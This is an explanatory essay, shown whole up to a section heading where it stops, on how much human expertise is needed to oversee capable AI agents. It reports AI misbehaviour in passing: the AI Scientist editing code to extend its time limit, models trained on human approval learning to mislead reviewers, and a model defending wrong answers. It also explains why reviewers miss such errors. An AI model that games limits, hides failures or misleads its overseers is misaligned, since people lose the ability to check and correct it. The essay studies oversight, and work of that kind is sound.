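# Does overseeing more capable AI agents demand more or less human expertise?

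## What does it mean to oversee an AI agent, and what kinds of expertise can it take?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little instruction along the way. Companies give agents work that programmers, analysts and researchers used to do, and commonly ask a person to check the result before anyone relies on it. People who study this oversight disagree about how much that person needs to know, and whether they need to know more or less as agents improve.

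An online shop that accepts returns of whole orders might, for example, want to let customers return part of an order. An engineer describes the feature to a coding agent in a few sentences. An hour later the agent submits a pull request, a proposed code change that someone has to review before it is added. The change is 500 lines long, spread over a dozen files, and comes with a summary and a note that all the tests pass. The engineer can approve it or send it back. To choose well, she probably has to be able to read the programming language. But even code with no technical faults could refund the full delivery charge for a single returned item, and whether that is a mistake depends on the shop's policy, which isn't stated in the code.

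### What agents do, and how well

An agent differs from a chatbot in how much the user leaves to it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer drawing on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) describe the user as handing over discretion as well as action. The user states a goal, a language model turns it into a plan, and software tools carry out the plan. The work can drift from the goal at each of these steps. When the company Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist, a 2024 system for automating research, some experiments ran past the testers' time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments run faster. Someone who looked only at the final result could easily have missed this.

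Agents in late 2026 are strong but uneven. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model can fill in online forms, update customer records, analyse scientific data, and install and test software. A common measure for longer jobs is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which an agent succeeds with a given probability, such as 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue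 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports weaker results from the same update. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Agents perform worse outside the benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on a test in which human judges compare agents' work on whole freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, with a paid professional's version. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects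 when the test came out and on 16.1% by July 2026, as The Decoder reports. So agents do best on tasks where a machine can check the answer, which are also the tasks where a human reviewer can add least.

### Auditing, monitoring and steering

Oversight means checking and steering an AI system's work, and correcting or stopping it when needed. The reviewer is the person who judges whether a piece of that work is acceptable. The reviewer is often also the user, as at the online shop, where the engineer wants her feature but also has to guard against the harm it might do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists this double role as one reason oversight of agents goes badly.

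Passi and Singh divide the work into three practices. Auditing happens after the agent has finished, when someone examines the result and, ideally, the record of how the agent reached it. That record can be long. When researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east, the agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Monitoring means watching the agent while it works, which involves just as much information and adds time pressure. Steering happens before the work starts, when the user limits what the agent may touch, agrees on a plan with it, and supplies facts it would otherwise have to guess.

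*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, who did a good deal of steering and auditing but hardly any monitoring. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others drafted the design with the agent before it wrote any code. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks that ended quickly, which the paper suggests may be why so few monitored them. Twelve of the 17 worked at one company, so the pattern may partly reflect that company's habits. It may also be out of date, since an early mistake can compound much further in a task the size of a working week.

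The practices make different demands on the same person. An engineer who steers has to think of the delivery charge before any code exists, while one who audits has the refund calculation in front of her and only has to notice what is odd about it. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026), which deals with testing agents before release, puts nearly all the expert's work at the beginning. A human expert designs the tests and adds traps specific to the field, then software runs them, and the expert does not read every response.

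Expertise alone is not enough to oversee an agent well. Passi and Singh list four conditions: the overseer must know what the system can and cannot do, see enough of what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to step in on time. For example, an expert engineer who can stop an agent but cannot see its actions will not know when to stop it.

### Four kinds of expertise

"Expertise" covers several things, and one person may not have them all. Domain expertise is knowledge of the work's subject, such as programming and databases for the refund feature, statistics for a data analysis, or breast imaging for a mammogram. It comes in degrees, and people sometimes review work at the edge of what they know. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month before. The developer had gone through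 every line and thought the code "looked legit". The feature worked, but a Go specialist might have noticed problems that the developer missed.

Context knowledge is knowledge of the particular system, organisation or purpose that the work must fit, such as the shop's policy on delivery charges. Programming skill can't supply it. METR deliberately leaves most of it out of its tests, to be fair to both humans and machines. Its two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who knows the project might need much less time. A long time horizon is thus weak evidence about work that depends on local knowledge. Another of the interviewed developers read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on this developer to know exactly how the code worked when they made decisions about connecting their own systems.

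Overseeing an agent also takes skill at reviewing, which includes knowing where to look first in a large change, when to run the code instead of reading it, and how to stay attentive at the fortieth request of the day. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve repeatedly stop looking closely at what they approve. This alone can make an excellent programmer a poor reviewer. An organisation can measure reviewing skill directly by slipping known-bad outputs into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends.

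The last kind of expertise is knowledge of how AI systems fail, which differs from how people fail. A colleague who writes a clear and confident summary has usually understood the job, but an agent can write one that conceals failures, and agents sometimes refer to code that does not exist. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took fluent prose or the mere presence of citations as signs of accuracy. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI in investigative work, lists the minimum familiarity with language models needed for meaningful oversight as a question nobody has yet studied.

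### The level of expertise and the number of hours

How much each reviewer must know is separate from how many hours of reviewers' time an organisation needs, and one can rise while the other falls. If agents submit N pieces of work a week, people review a share s of them, and each review takes t hours, then oversight takes N × s × t hours a week.

Suppose agents at the online shop submit 200 changes a week and an ordinary engineer spends half an hour reviewing each, for a total of 100 hours. Then the agents improve, automatic checks clear nine changes in ten, and a payments specialist spends two hours on each of the remaining 20. Review now requires more expertise but takes only 40 hours. Suppose instead that better tools let a junior employee check each change in ten minutes, and the agents submit 2,000 changes a week. Review then requires less expertise but takes more than 330 hours.

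*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that the hours people spend on review deserve more attention. Scalable oversight usually refers to methods for supervising AI systems that know more than people do or produce more than people can read. The essay focuses on cases where people could understand any one action if they spent long enough on it, but there are far too many actions for that. It considers this problem more central than single actions that no human could understand, which discussions of scalable oversight tend to focus on. When there are too many actions to review fully, an organisation has to decide how much human labour to spend on each, and that amount determines how subtle a problem its reviewers can find. Speed also matters, since agents may sit idle while they wait for a verdict.

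Adding more review does not always improve oversight. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that the quality of review drops when approval requests are too frequent or must be answered under time pressure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a maximum load for each reviewer, above which the organisation must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more people. It also proposes leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules and saving human attention for actions that are irreversible or new, so the people still reviewing would see fewer but harder cases.

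### Four answers

People give roughly four answers to the question of how better agents will change the need for expertise. They often have different kinds of expertise in mind, so more than one answer can be right.

Some expect overseeing more capable agents to demand more expertise, because as agents stop making obvious mistakes, the remaining errors are subtler and only someone who knows the subject well will see them. Mitchell and colleagues hold that a person who approves an agent's steps must assess each decision as a task expert would. Passi and Singh add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users grow complacent.

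Others expect overseeing more capable agents to demand less expertise, because they think checking is easier than doing and AI can help with the checking. In the comments on *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, one participant points out that a reviewer doesn't have to know the best answer, only how good the given answer is. In interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, one developer found test results easier to review than code, and another thought nobody would have to look at the code if the tests were good enough.

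A third view is that the kind of expertise changes. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the developer's core skill moving from mastering a language's syntax towards design, critique and review. *Agent-Native Applications* keeps people involved where the work needs human authority, knowledge of context or a clearer statement of what someone wants. The engineer at the shop would then spend less time on the 500 lines and more on deciding what a partial return should do.

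The most pessimistic answer is that eventually no human expertise will be enough, because agents will produce work with properties that people cannot understand however long they study it. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* takes that possibility seriously but finds it implausible for the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society, if overseers could spend a project's whole budget examining one dangerous action. But overseers will have to examine a great many actions, with only a small budget for each.

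## Is checking work easier than doing it?

Checking work is easier than doing it for some kinds of work but not for others. People who expect oversight to need less expertise usually rely on the claim that checking is easier. If that were true in general, a reviewer could stay useful long after the agent had become better than her at the task.

### Problems that are hard to solve and easy to check

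Someone looking by hand for the two primes whose product is 8,633 can try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and will succeed at the 24th prime, 89. Checking the proposed answer, 89 × 97, takes only one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that with two primes of 1,000 digits each, checking takes a split second and finding them is practically impossible. Checking also requires less knowledge, because fast factoring methods draw on advanced number theory while multiplication is school arithmetic.

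The AI researcher Jason Wei gives more everyday examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeated digits. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but a layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. Wei also lists tasks that are no easier to check than to do. Following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

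The same piece of work can be easy to check in one respect and hard in another. Whether a layperson can tell that the Instagram site works depends on what "works" means. She can see that the photos load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely.

According to Wei's "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If he is right, agents will first master tasks that are easy to check, and the work that still needs a human reviewer will be harder to check than average.

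### What P versus NP shows about review

Computer scientists have a formal version of the asymmetry between checking work and doing it. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems have answers that are quick to check but not quick to find.

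John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that this is weak evidence about checking in general, because NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check. As a counterexample, he points out that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can determine whether any given program stops.

A commenter on Wentworth's essay notes that the factoring example can be turned around too. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone who receives only the product has to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the sender includes the two primes, the check is easy. How hard work is to check therefore depends on what evidence comes with it, and a reviewer can refuse work that comes without enough. Another commenter applies this point to Wentworth's own example, where a client who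 asked for a program that stops can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop. The engineer at the online shop could likewise send back the 500-line change and ask for five small ones.

According to another comment, checking the answer to a yes-or-no problem never has to be harder than solving it, because the checker can ignore the proof and solve the problem from scratch. But a reviewer who does this needs all the skill that the task required, and she can't do it once the agent's abilities exceed hers. P and NP also concern problems with an exact rule for what counts as correct, which a reviewer doesn't have when she decides whether a new feature is good enough.

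### Finding a flaw, and confirming that there are none

One reply to Wentworth is that, in experience, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth answers that reviewing is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch everything. If missing a problem meant a death sentence, he expects that almost nobody would feel competent to review. The other side replies that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that threat either, and that delegating work to AI only requires a meaningful chance of catching bad work. The chance required depends on the harm. A modest catch rate may deter a human fraudster, who has a career to lose, but it does little about honest mistakes in a payment system, where every missed mistake reaches customers.

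Opinions differ on how hard it is to check code for subtle bugs, because finding a bug is a different task from confirming one. In the 1970s the computer scientist Brian Kernighan remarked that debugging is twice as hard as writing a program, so someone who writes the cleverest code they can won't be clever enough to debug it. This was a quip rather than a measurement, but it suggests that people may struggle to review code from an agent more skilled than they are. However, the alignment researcher Jan Leike argues in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that a person who would struggle to find a bug can much more easily judge whether a bug that an AI points out is real.

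Wentworth's main critic looked at entries from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C code. Laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. This does not reassure Wentworth, because people would mostly fail to notice flaws that are too hard to recognise, even if such flaws were common. The critic replies that software offers an independent test, because someone who believes a program is insecure can prove it by breaking in.

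Confirming that nothing is wrong is harder. As another commenter says, an AI that keeps pointing out bugs gives no assurance that the last one is gone. One example shows that a bug exists, but the reviewer has to check everywhere one could be to show that there are none. That spreads her effort over the whole program, even when an attacker has concentrated on hiding a single flaw.

A research plan is even harder to judge, because nobody can show in advance that it will fail. A reviewer has to predict how it will go, and her best guide is probably knowledge of how similar plans turned out, which is much the same knowledge she would need to write a good plan herself.

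### Tests and specifications

People can make work easier to check by doing some of the thinking beforehand. Wei's examples are an answer key for a maths competition and a set of tests for a program. At the online shop, someone could write a test to check that when a customer returns one of three items, the refund leaves out the delivery charge. A machine can then run that test on every future change. The shop still needs someone who knows its policy when the test is written, but much less at each review.

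Zietsman (2026) tested review without such a specification in small experiments, planting bugs in short functions and having AI models review the code. Claude caught all five textbook bugs in every run, but did worse on functions that broke a professional convention. One function interpolated interest rates in a way that bond markets don't use, and in all five runs Claude raised an unrelated concern about sorting and passed the code. Scenarios that set out the required result in advance caught every bug, though the comparison favors them because whoever wrote them knew where the bugs were. The reviewers were all AI models, but a human who didn't know the convention would have had the same difficulty, since nothing in the code shows that it is wrong.

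Tests cover only what somebody thought to test. METR asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into open-source projects, to review 296 AI-written pull requests alongside human-written ones, without telling them which were which. Most of the AI changes had passed an automated grader, but the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those, even after METR adjusted for how strict and inconsistent maintainers are. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, all of which their projects had merged. Some of the rejected AI changes broke other code or didn't fix the problem, and others were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The newest agents in the study date from late 2025 and couldn't revise their work after feedback, so current agents would probably do better.

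Some of what maintainers know can be turned into tests. Li (2026), in *SWE-Gate*, wrote tests for requirements taken from real review comments. About a third of the AI repairs that passed the ordinary tests (221 of 644) failed these. A machine could apply the reviewers' standards, but only after experienced reviewers had put them into words. Even merged changes often need more work. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects.

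### Formal proofs and the 722 manuscripts

Mathematics has the most thorough automatic check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, in practice by a computer. Writing one used to take enormous labour. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. It has 13 million lines of Lean, the proof language most popular with mathematicians.

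On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, covering 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. Lean would have rejected a proof containing that error.

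Lean checks that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the paper's claim. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the example is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement but would never accept a proof of it, so this error would be discovered. A misstatement that is true, and easier to prove than the real theorem, could go unnoticed.

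Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code checks only a corollary, so someone still has to check the proof of the main result. A mathematician who reads Lean can usually spot such a mismatch quickly. According to Xena, there is no reason to expect bad news from the remaining checks, though for many of the papers nobody had yet done them. The reviewer no longer has to follow the proof, which may be the hardest part of the paper, but she has to know Lean and know the subject well enough to recognise the theorem.

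Someone also has to make sure the checking software is correct. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that people discovered a spate of bugs in Lean's core and other proof checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Breitner responded by building a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness, and mathematicians used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If a few specialists get one such program right, everyone else can avoid checking millions of lines themselves.

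### Do managers already do this?

Managers routinely supervise specialists who know more than they do. *Supervising unreliable experts* argues that overseeing AI is the same problem, and that companies already have methods for it, such as peer review, reporting lines, exercises in which one team attacks another's work, and reviews of past projects. It is an opinion piece without data, so each method still needs to be tested on AI.

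A manager can trust a surgeon or an accountant partly because of their track record. A track record is useful when mistakes are eventually discovered and the person stays the same. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a good record on short tasks may not carry over to long ones. But a company can test a model on thousands of tasks with known answers before relying on it, far more than it could ask a job applicant to do.

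A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each misses one flaw in five and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25, but if they have the same blind spots, both will still miss one in five. Zietsman found both different and shared mistakes when he gave buggy functions to four AI models. One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Claude approved it every time and defended the wrong figures, while Google's Gemini caught the swap every time. But in another function, all four models always missed a violation of a rule about which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis.

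Audits let a manager with less expertise oversee work by checking a sample of it, but they require an expert auditor elsewhere in the organisation. *Supervising unreliable experts* warns that supervisors who are too far removed from the subject make poor decisions. It recommends that they sit in on expert reviews to learn what good questions sound like.

Human specialists also have something to lose. One commenter on Wentworth's essay says that code reviewers at companies can be fooled because they assume good intent, and that companies rely partly on the threat of firing or suing anyone who does harm. An AI agent has no job or savings to lose. The analogy with managers supports overseeing AI with less expertise at the top, but gives little reason to think an organisation can do without experts altogether.

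### The price of a careful check

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that human time will often limit oversight before people's ability to recognise flaws does, though much of this debate is about that ability. He compares overseers to researchers who write jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules. These researchers can write jailbreaks, but too slowly to produce a fresh batch whenever the model changes. He suggests that developers may do better to train future models on a few human judgements that take a lot of effort than on many that take little. He bases this on reasoning rather than measurements, and he calls for experiments on how the quality of oversight changes with the resources devoted to it.

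Formal mathematics already provides an example. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. To be sure the formal statement is right, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. Specialists could surely do that, but Xena's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

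If time is what limits oversight, expertise matters partly because it saves time. A bond specialist might notice Zietsman's interest-rate bug in a minute. A general programmer could also find it after an afternoon of reading about bond markets, but only if she suspected there was a convention to look up. With 20 more functions to review that day, she would probably approve the code.

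## How does the reviewer's task change as the agent gets better?

As an agent gets better, a reviewer has fewer flaws to find and more good work she might reject by mistake. If her skill stays the same, her review can eventually make the work worse.

### When review lowers accuracy

Suppose an agent at the online shop submits 1,000 changes, of which 200 are flawed. The reviewer's catch rate, the share of flawed work she identifies as flawed, is 80%. Her false-alarm rate, the share of sound work she wrongly rejects, is 10%. She catches 160 flawed changes and rejects 80 sound ones. If she repairs everything she catches, and every sound change she rejects ends up wrong, then 120 changes are wrong after her review, down from 200. Later the agent improves until only 20 changes in 1,000 are flawed. The same reviewer now catches 16 of those and rejects 98 sound ones, so 102 changes are wrong after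 her review, compared with 20 without it.

More generally, let the agent err at rate e, and let the reviewer have catch rate c, false-alarm rate f and repair rate r, the share of caught errors that she actually puts right. Her review corrects a share e·c·r of all the work and spoils a share (1 − e)·f. It raises accuracy only when

c·r / f > (1 − e) / e

The table shows what this requires of a reviewer who repairs everything she catches (r = 1).

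| Agent's error rate | Required c/f | Highest tolerable f if c is 80% | Required d′ if c is 80% | Reviews per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 20% | 1.7 | 6 |
| 2% | 49 | 1.6% | 3.0 | 63 |
| 0.5% | 199 | 0.4% | 3.5 | 250 |

Psychologists use d′ ("d-prime") to measure how well someone can tell two kinds of thing apart. Suppose each change looks suspicious to the reviewer to some degree, and the reviewer rejects any change above a certain threshold. Suspicion follows one bell curve for sound changes and another, with a higher average, for flawed ones. The curves overlap, and d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. If the reviewer rejects a share c of the flawed changes and a share f of the sound ones, then d′ = z(c) − z(f), where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it.

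A reviewer can move her threshold at will, but a higher d′ probably takes more expertise or time. The reviewer at the shop has a d′ of about 2.1. Once the agent errs only 2% of the time, she can avoid doing harm by rejecting only the changes that alarm her most, but she hardly helps. Under this model, at the threshold that leaves the fewest wrong changes, she catches about four of the 20 flawed changes and rejects about two sound ones.

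Real reviewers can fall well short of the figures in the table. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the output of an AI system that rates teaching videos, after researchers had planted errors in it. The experts caught 44% of the errors with a 10% false-alarm rate, a d′ of about 1.1. Overruling the system whenever they flagged an error would do more good than harm only if the system erred more than about 18% of the time. The experts also often noticed an error without acting on it. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

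### When a false alarm costs little

The formula gives a missed error and a false alarm equal weight, but they are seldom equally bad. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the required ratio shrinks by a factor of k. At an error rate of 0.5% and with misses 100 times as bad, c·r/f only has to exceed 2. Misses may well be that much worse for the shop, since a wrong refund reaches customers while a needless query takes the agent a few minutes.

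A reviewer can also query work instead of overruling it. If the agent or a colleague then rechecks the work, and only one in 20 of the correct changes she queries ends up wrong, the required ratio at a 0.5% error rate falls from 199 to about 10. Querying helps less if the agent talks her out of correct objections, because then r falls too. In Zietsman's tests, Claude defended fuel reserves that were wrong.

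Better agents don't always make fewer errors either, because people give them harder work. A company that always gave its agents tasks as long as METR's 50% time horizon would face a 50% error rate with every new model, and c·r/f would only have to exceed 1. But the tasks would get longer and harder, so a reviewer might need more expertise just to maintain her catch rate.

### What happened when people had the last word

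*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, measured in standard deviations). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

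Two of the tasks Vaccaro and colleagues discuss show why the reviewer's skill matters. In both, the AI was right 73% of the time, so the required ratio was 2.7. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they spoiled more of its answers than they corrected. People classifying bird pictures were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they corrected at least 63% of its mistakes. Both experiments used the same interface and the same pool of participants. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

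In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does. But most of the tasks were choices from a fixed list, where the person could only accept or overrule the AI's choice, so the results apply less to reviewers who can send work back with a question. On average, people did better with AI than alone (+0.64), so the results also don't show that people should work without it.

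The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and most used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents collect 420 papers on generative AI and extract the results, which showed the same pattern. In the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35). Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, perhaps because a person who does her own part has fewer chances to make the AI's part worse. That finding is exploratory, and the authors checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

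### Rare errors are easier to miss

The table holds the catch rate at 80%, but catch rates tend to fall as errors become rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that consistently finds that when targets are rare, people's ability to distinguish them from non-targets (d′) changes little, but they demand more evidence before reporting one. They therefore miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms. Radiologists and airport screeners do the same, so professional training does not seem to prevent the effect.

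A higher threshold makes sense for someone who only wants to get as many answers right as possible, as the reviewer at the shop found. It does harm when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as with a tumour or a weapon. Feedback seems to drive the shift. In an experiment on road hazards that Caruso and colleagues describe, the effect appeared only when people learned whether their answers were right. A code reviewer probably gets lopsided feedback, because she soon hears when an objection was groundless but may never hear about a bug she let through.

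Adding reviewers may not solve this. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because voting helps only if each voter is right more often than not.

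Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images and get feedback on some of them. A fifth of the images that needed labels showed cancerous cells. People missed fewer of these when half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells than when a fifth did. Organisations can plant known-bad outputs in a review queue to measure their reviewers, and this result suggests that doing so might also keep the reviewers' thresholds from drifting. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn, and all of these experiments concern images, so whether the effect is as large in code review is an open question.

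### Errors that look right

The errors that remain may also be harder to see. Suppose an agent makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and a reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones, or 78% overall. A new model makes 8 of the obvious errors and 16 of the subtle ones. The reviewer's overall catch rate falls to 50%, though she is as good as before at catching each kind.

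The software engineer Diomidis Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026) that AI-written code lacks the usual warning signs. He points out that a programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change will fail. Someone who approves an AI's change after it has passed the tests never faces that check, and people often think they understand a mechanism better than they do. A colleague who thinks differently can notice many kinds of human slips, but a language model's code looks plausible even where it is wrong. He concludes that programmers need to understand a system better when they work with AI than without it. His evidence comes from general psychology, including studies of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking), not from measurements of code reviewers.

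Some experiments with AI-written text fit his argument. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that fluent, well-structured answers led evaluators to fill gaps and smooth over contradictions themselves. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who agreed with a model's conclusion looked less closely at its reasoning, and missing steps were the errors they found hardest to detect.

### Training on human approval

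Training can make a model's errors harder for reviewers to spot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that would get high ratings. If the raters can't see a certain kind of error, training doesn't discourage it, and the model may learn to make its wrong answers more convincing.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this with two small models. They trained one to write programs that passed two simple tests, because their reviewers mostly relied on a few simple tests. Ten students had up to ten minutes to judge each program. They accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs the model wrote before this training and 47.9% of those it wrote afterwards, while the share of its programs that were correct barely changed. The trained model wrote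 tangled code with fewer helper functions, so the students resorted to testing, and wrong programs often passed every test they wrote. The researchers found a similar rise in a reading task, where a model answered questions about long stories.

These figures now look doubtful, at least for the reading task. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original study's code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The model that supplied the ratings never saw the stories. Under those conditions, training could teach a model to be persuasive but not to be right. When the researchers fixed this in one of the two versions of the reading task, and also switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

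*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes the original researchers' reply that cutting inputs short is common in training software and that real raters lack the time to read long sources. The critics did not repeat the tests on people or rerun any of the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. Nobody has reliably measured how large the effect is in ordinary training, and models have changed a great deal since 2024.

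When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers instead of convincing ones, it misled people far less often. Developers can do that only where they can check correctness, so the problem should be worst in work that is hard to check.

### Four reasons to expect hidden errors in AI research

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, includes a lot of work of that kind. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of this research and so help to judge whether the next generation of agents is safe. The authors, who work at the AI Security Institute, argue that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. They give four reasons why an agent's errors may be harder to find than a human researcher's:

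- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones are mostly those that reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people don't expect. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for.
- Agents may come to rely on arguments that people can't evaluate.
- Agents with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. Ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe prove much less if they all share one false assumption.

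More expertise helps with some problems more than others. A specialist is more likely to catch subtle mistakes, and experience with agents should make their odd mistakes more familiar. But even experts can't check an argument that nobody can follow, and a specialist who reads one paper at a time won't see that ten papers share a flaw.

In most fields, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues say that alignment research can't count on this, because a company that wrongly concludes a model is safe may release it before anyone finds the error. Their argument is strongest for judgements without clear criteria, such as how much a set of experiments reveals about a future model. They concede that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is more hopeful about experimental work, because much of it resembles ordinary science, which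 people have a good record of evaluating.

People can trust an AI's work too much even when they know it is unreliable. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was usually but not always right, and online research still made them more confident in its wrong answers. In the LessWrong discussion of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, one commenter instead expects people to discount work they know to be unreliable. The commenter sees wasted effort as the main harm, because millions of AI-written papers would persuade people no more than thousands of human ones would. That may be right about researchers who have seen many bad papers.

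### Agents that make their work easier to check

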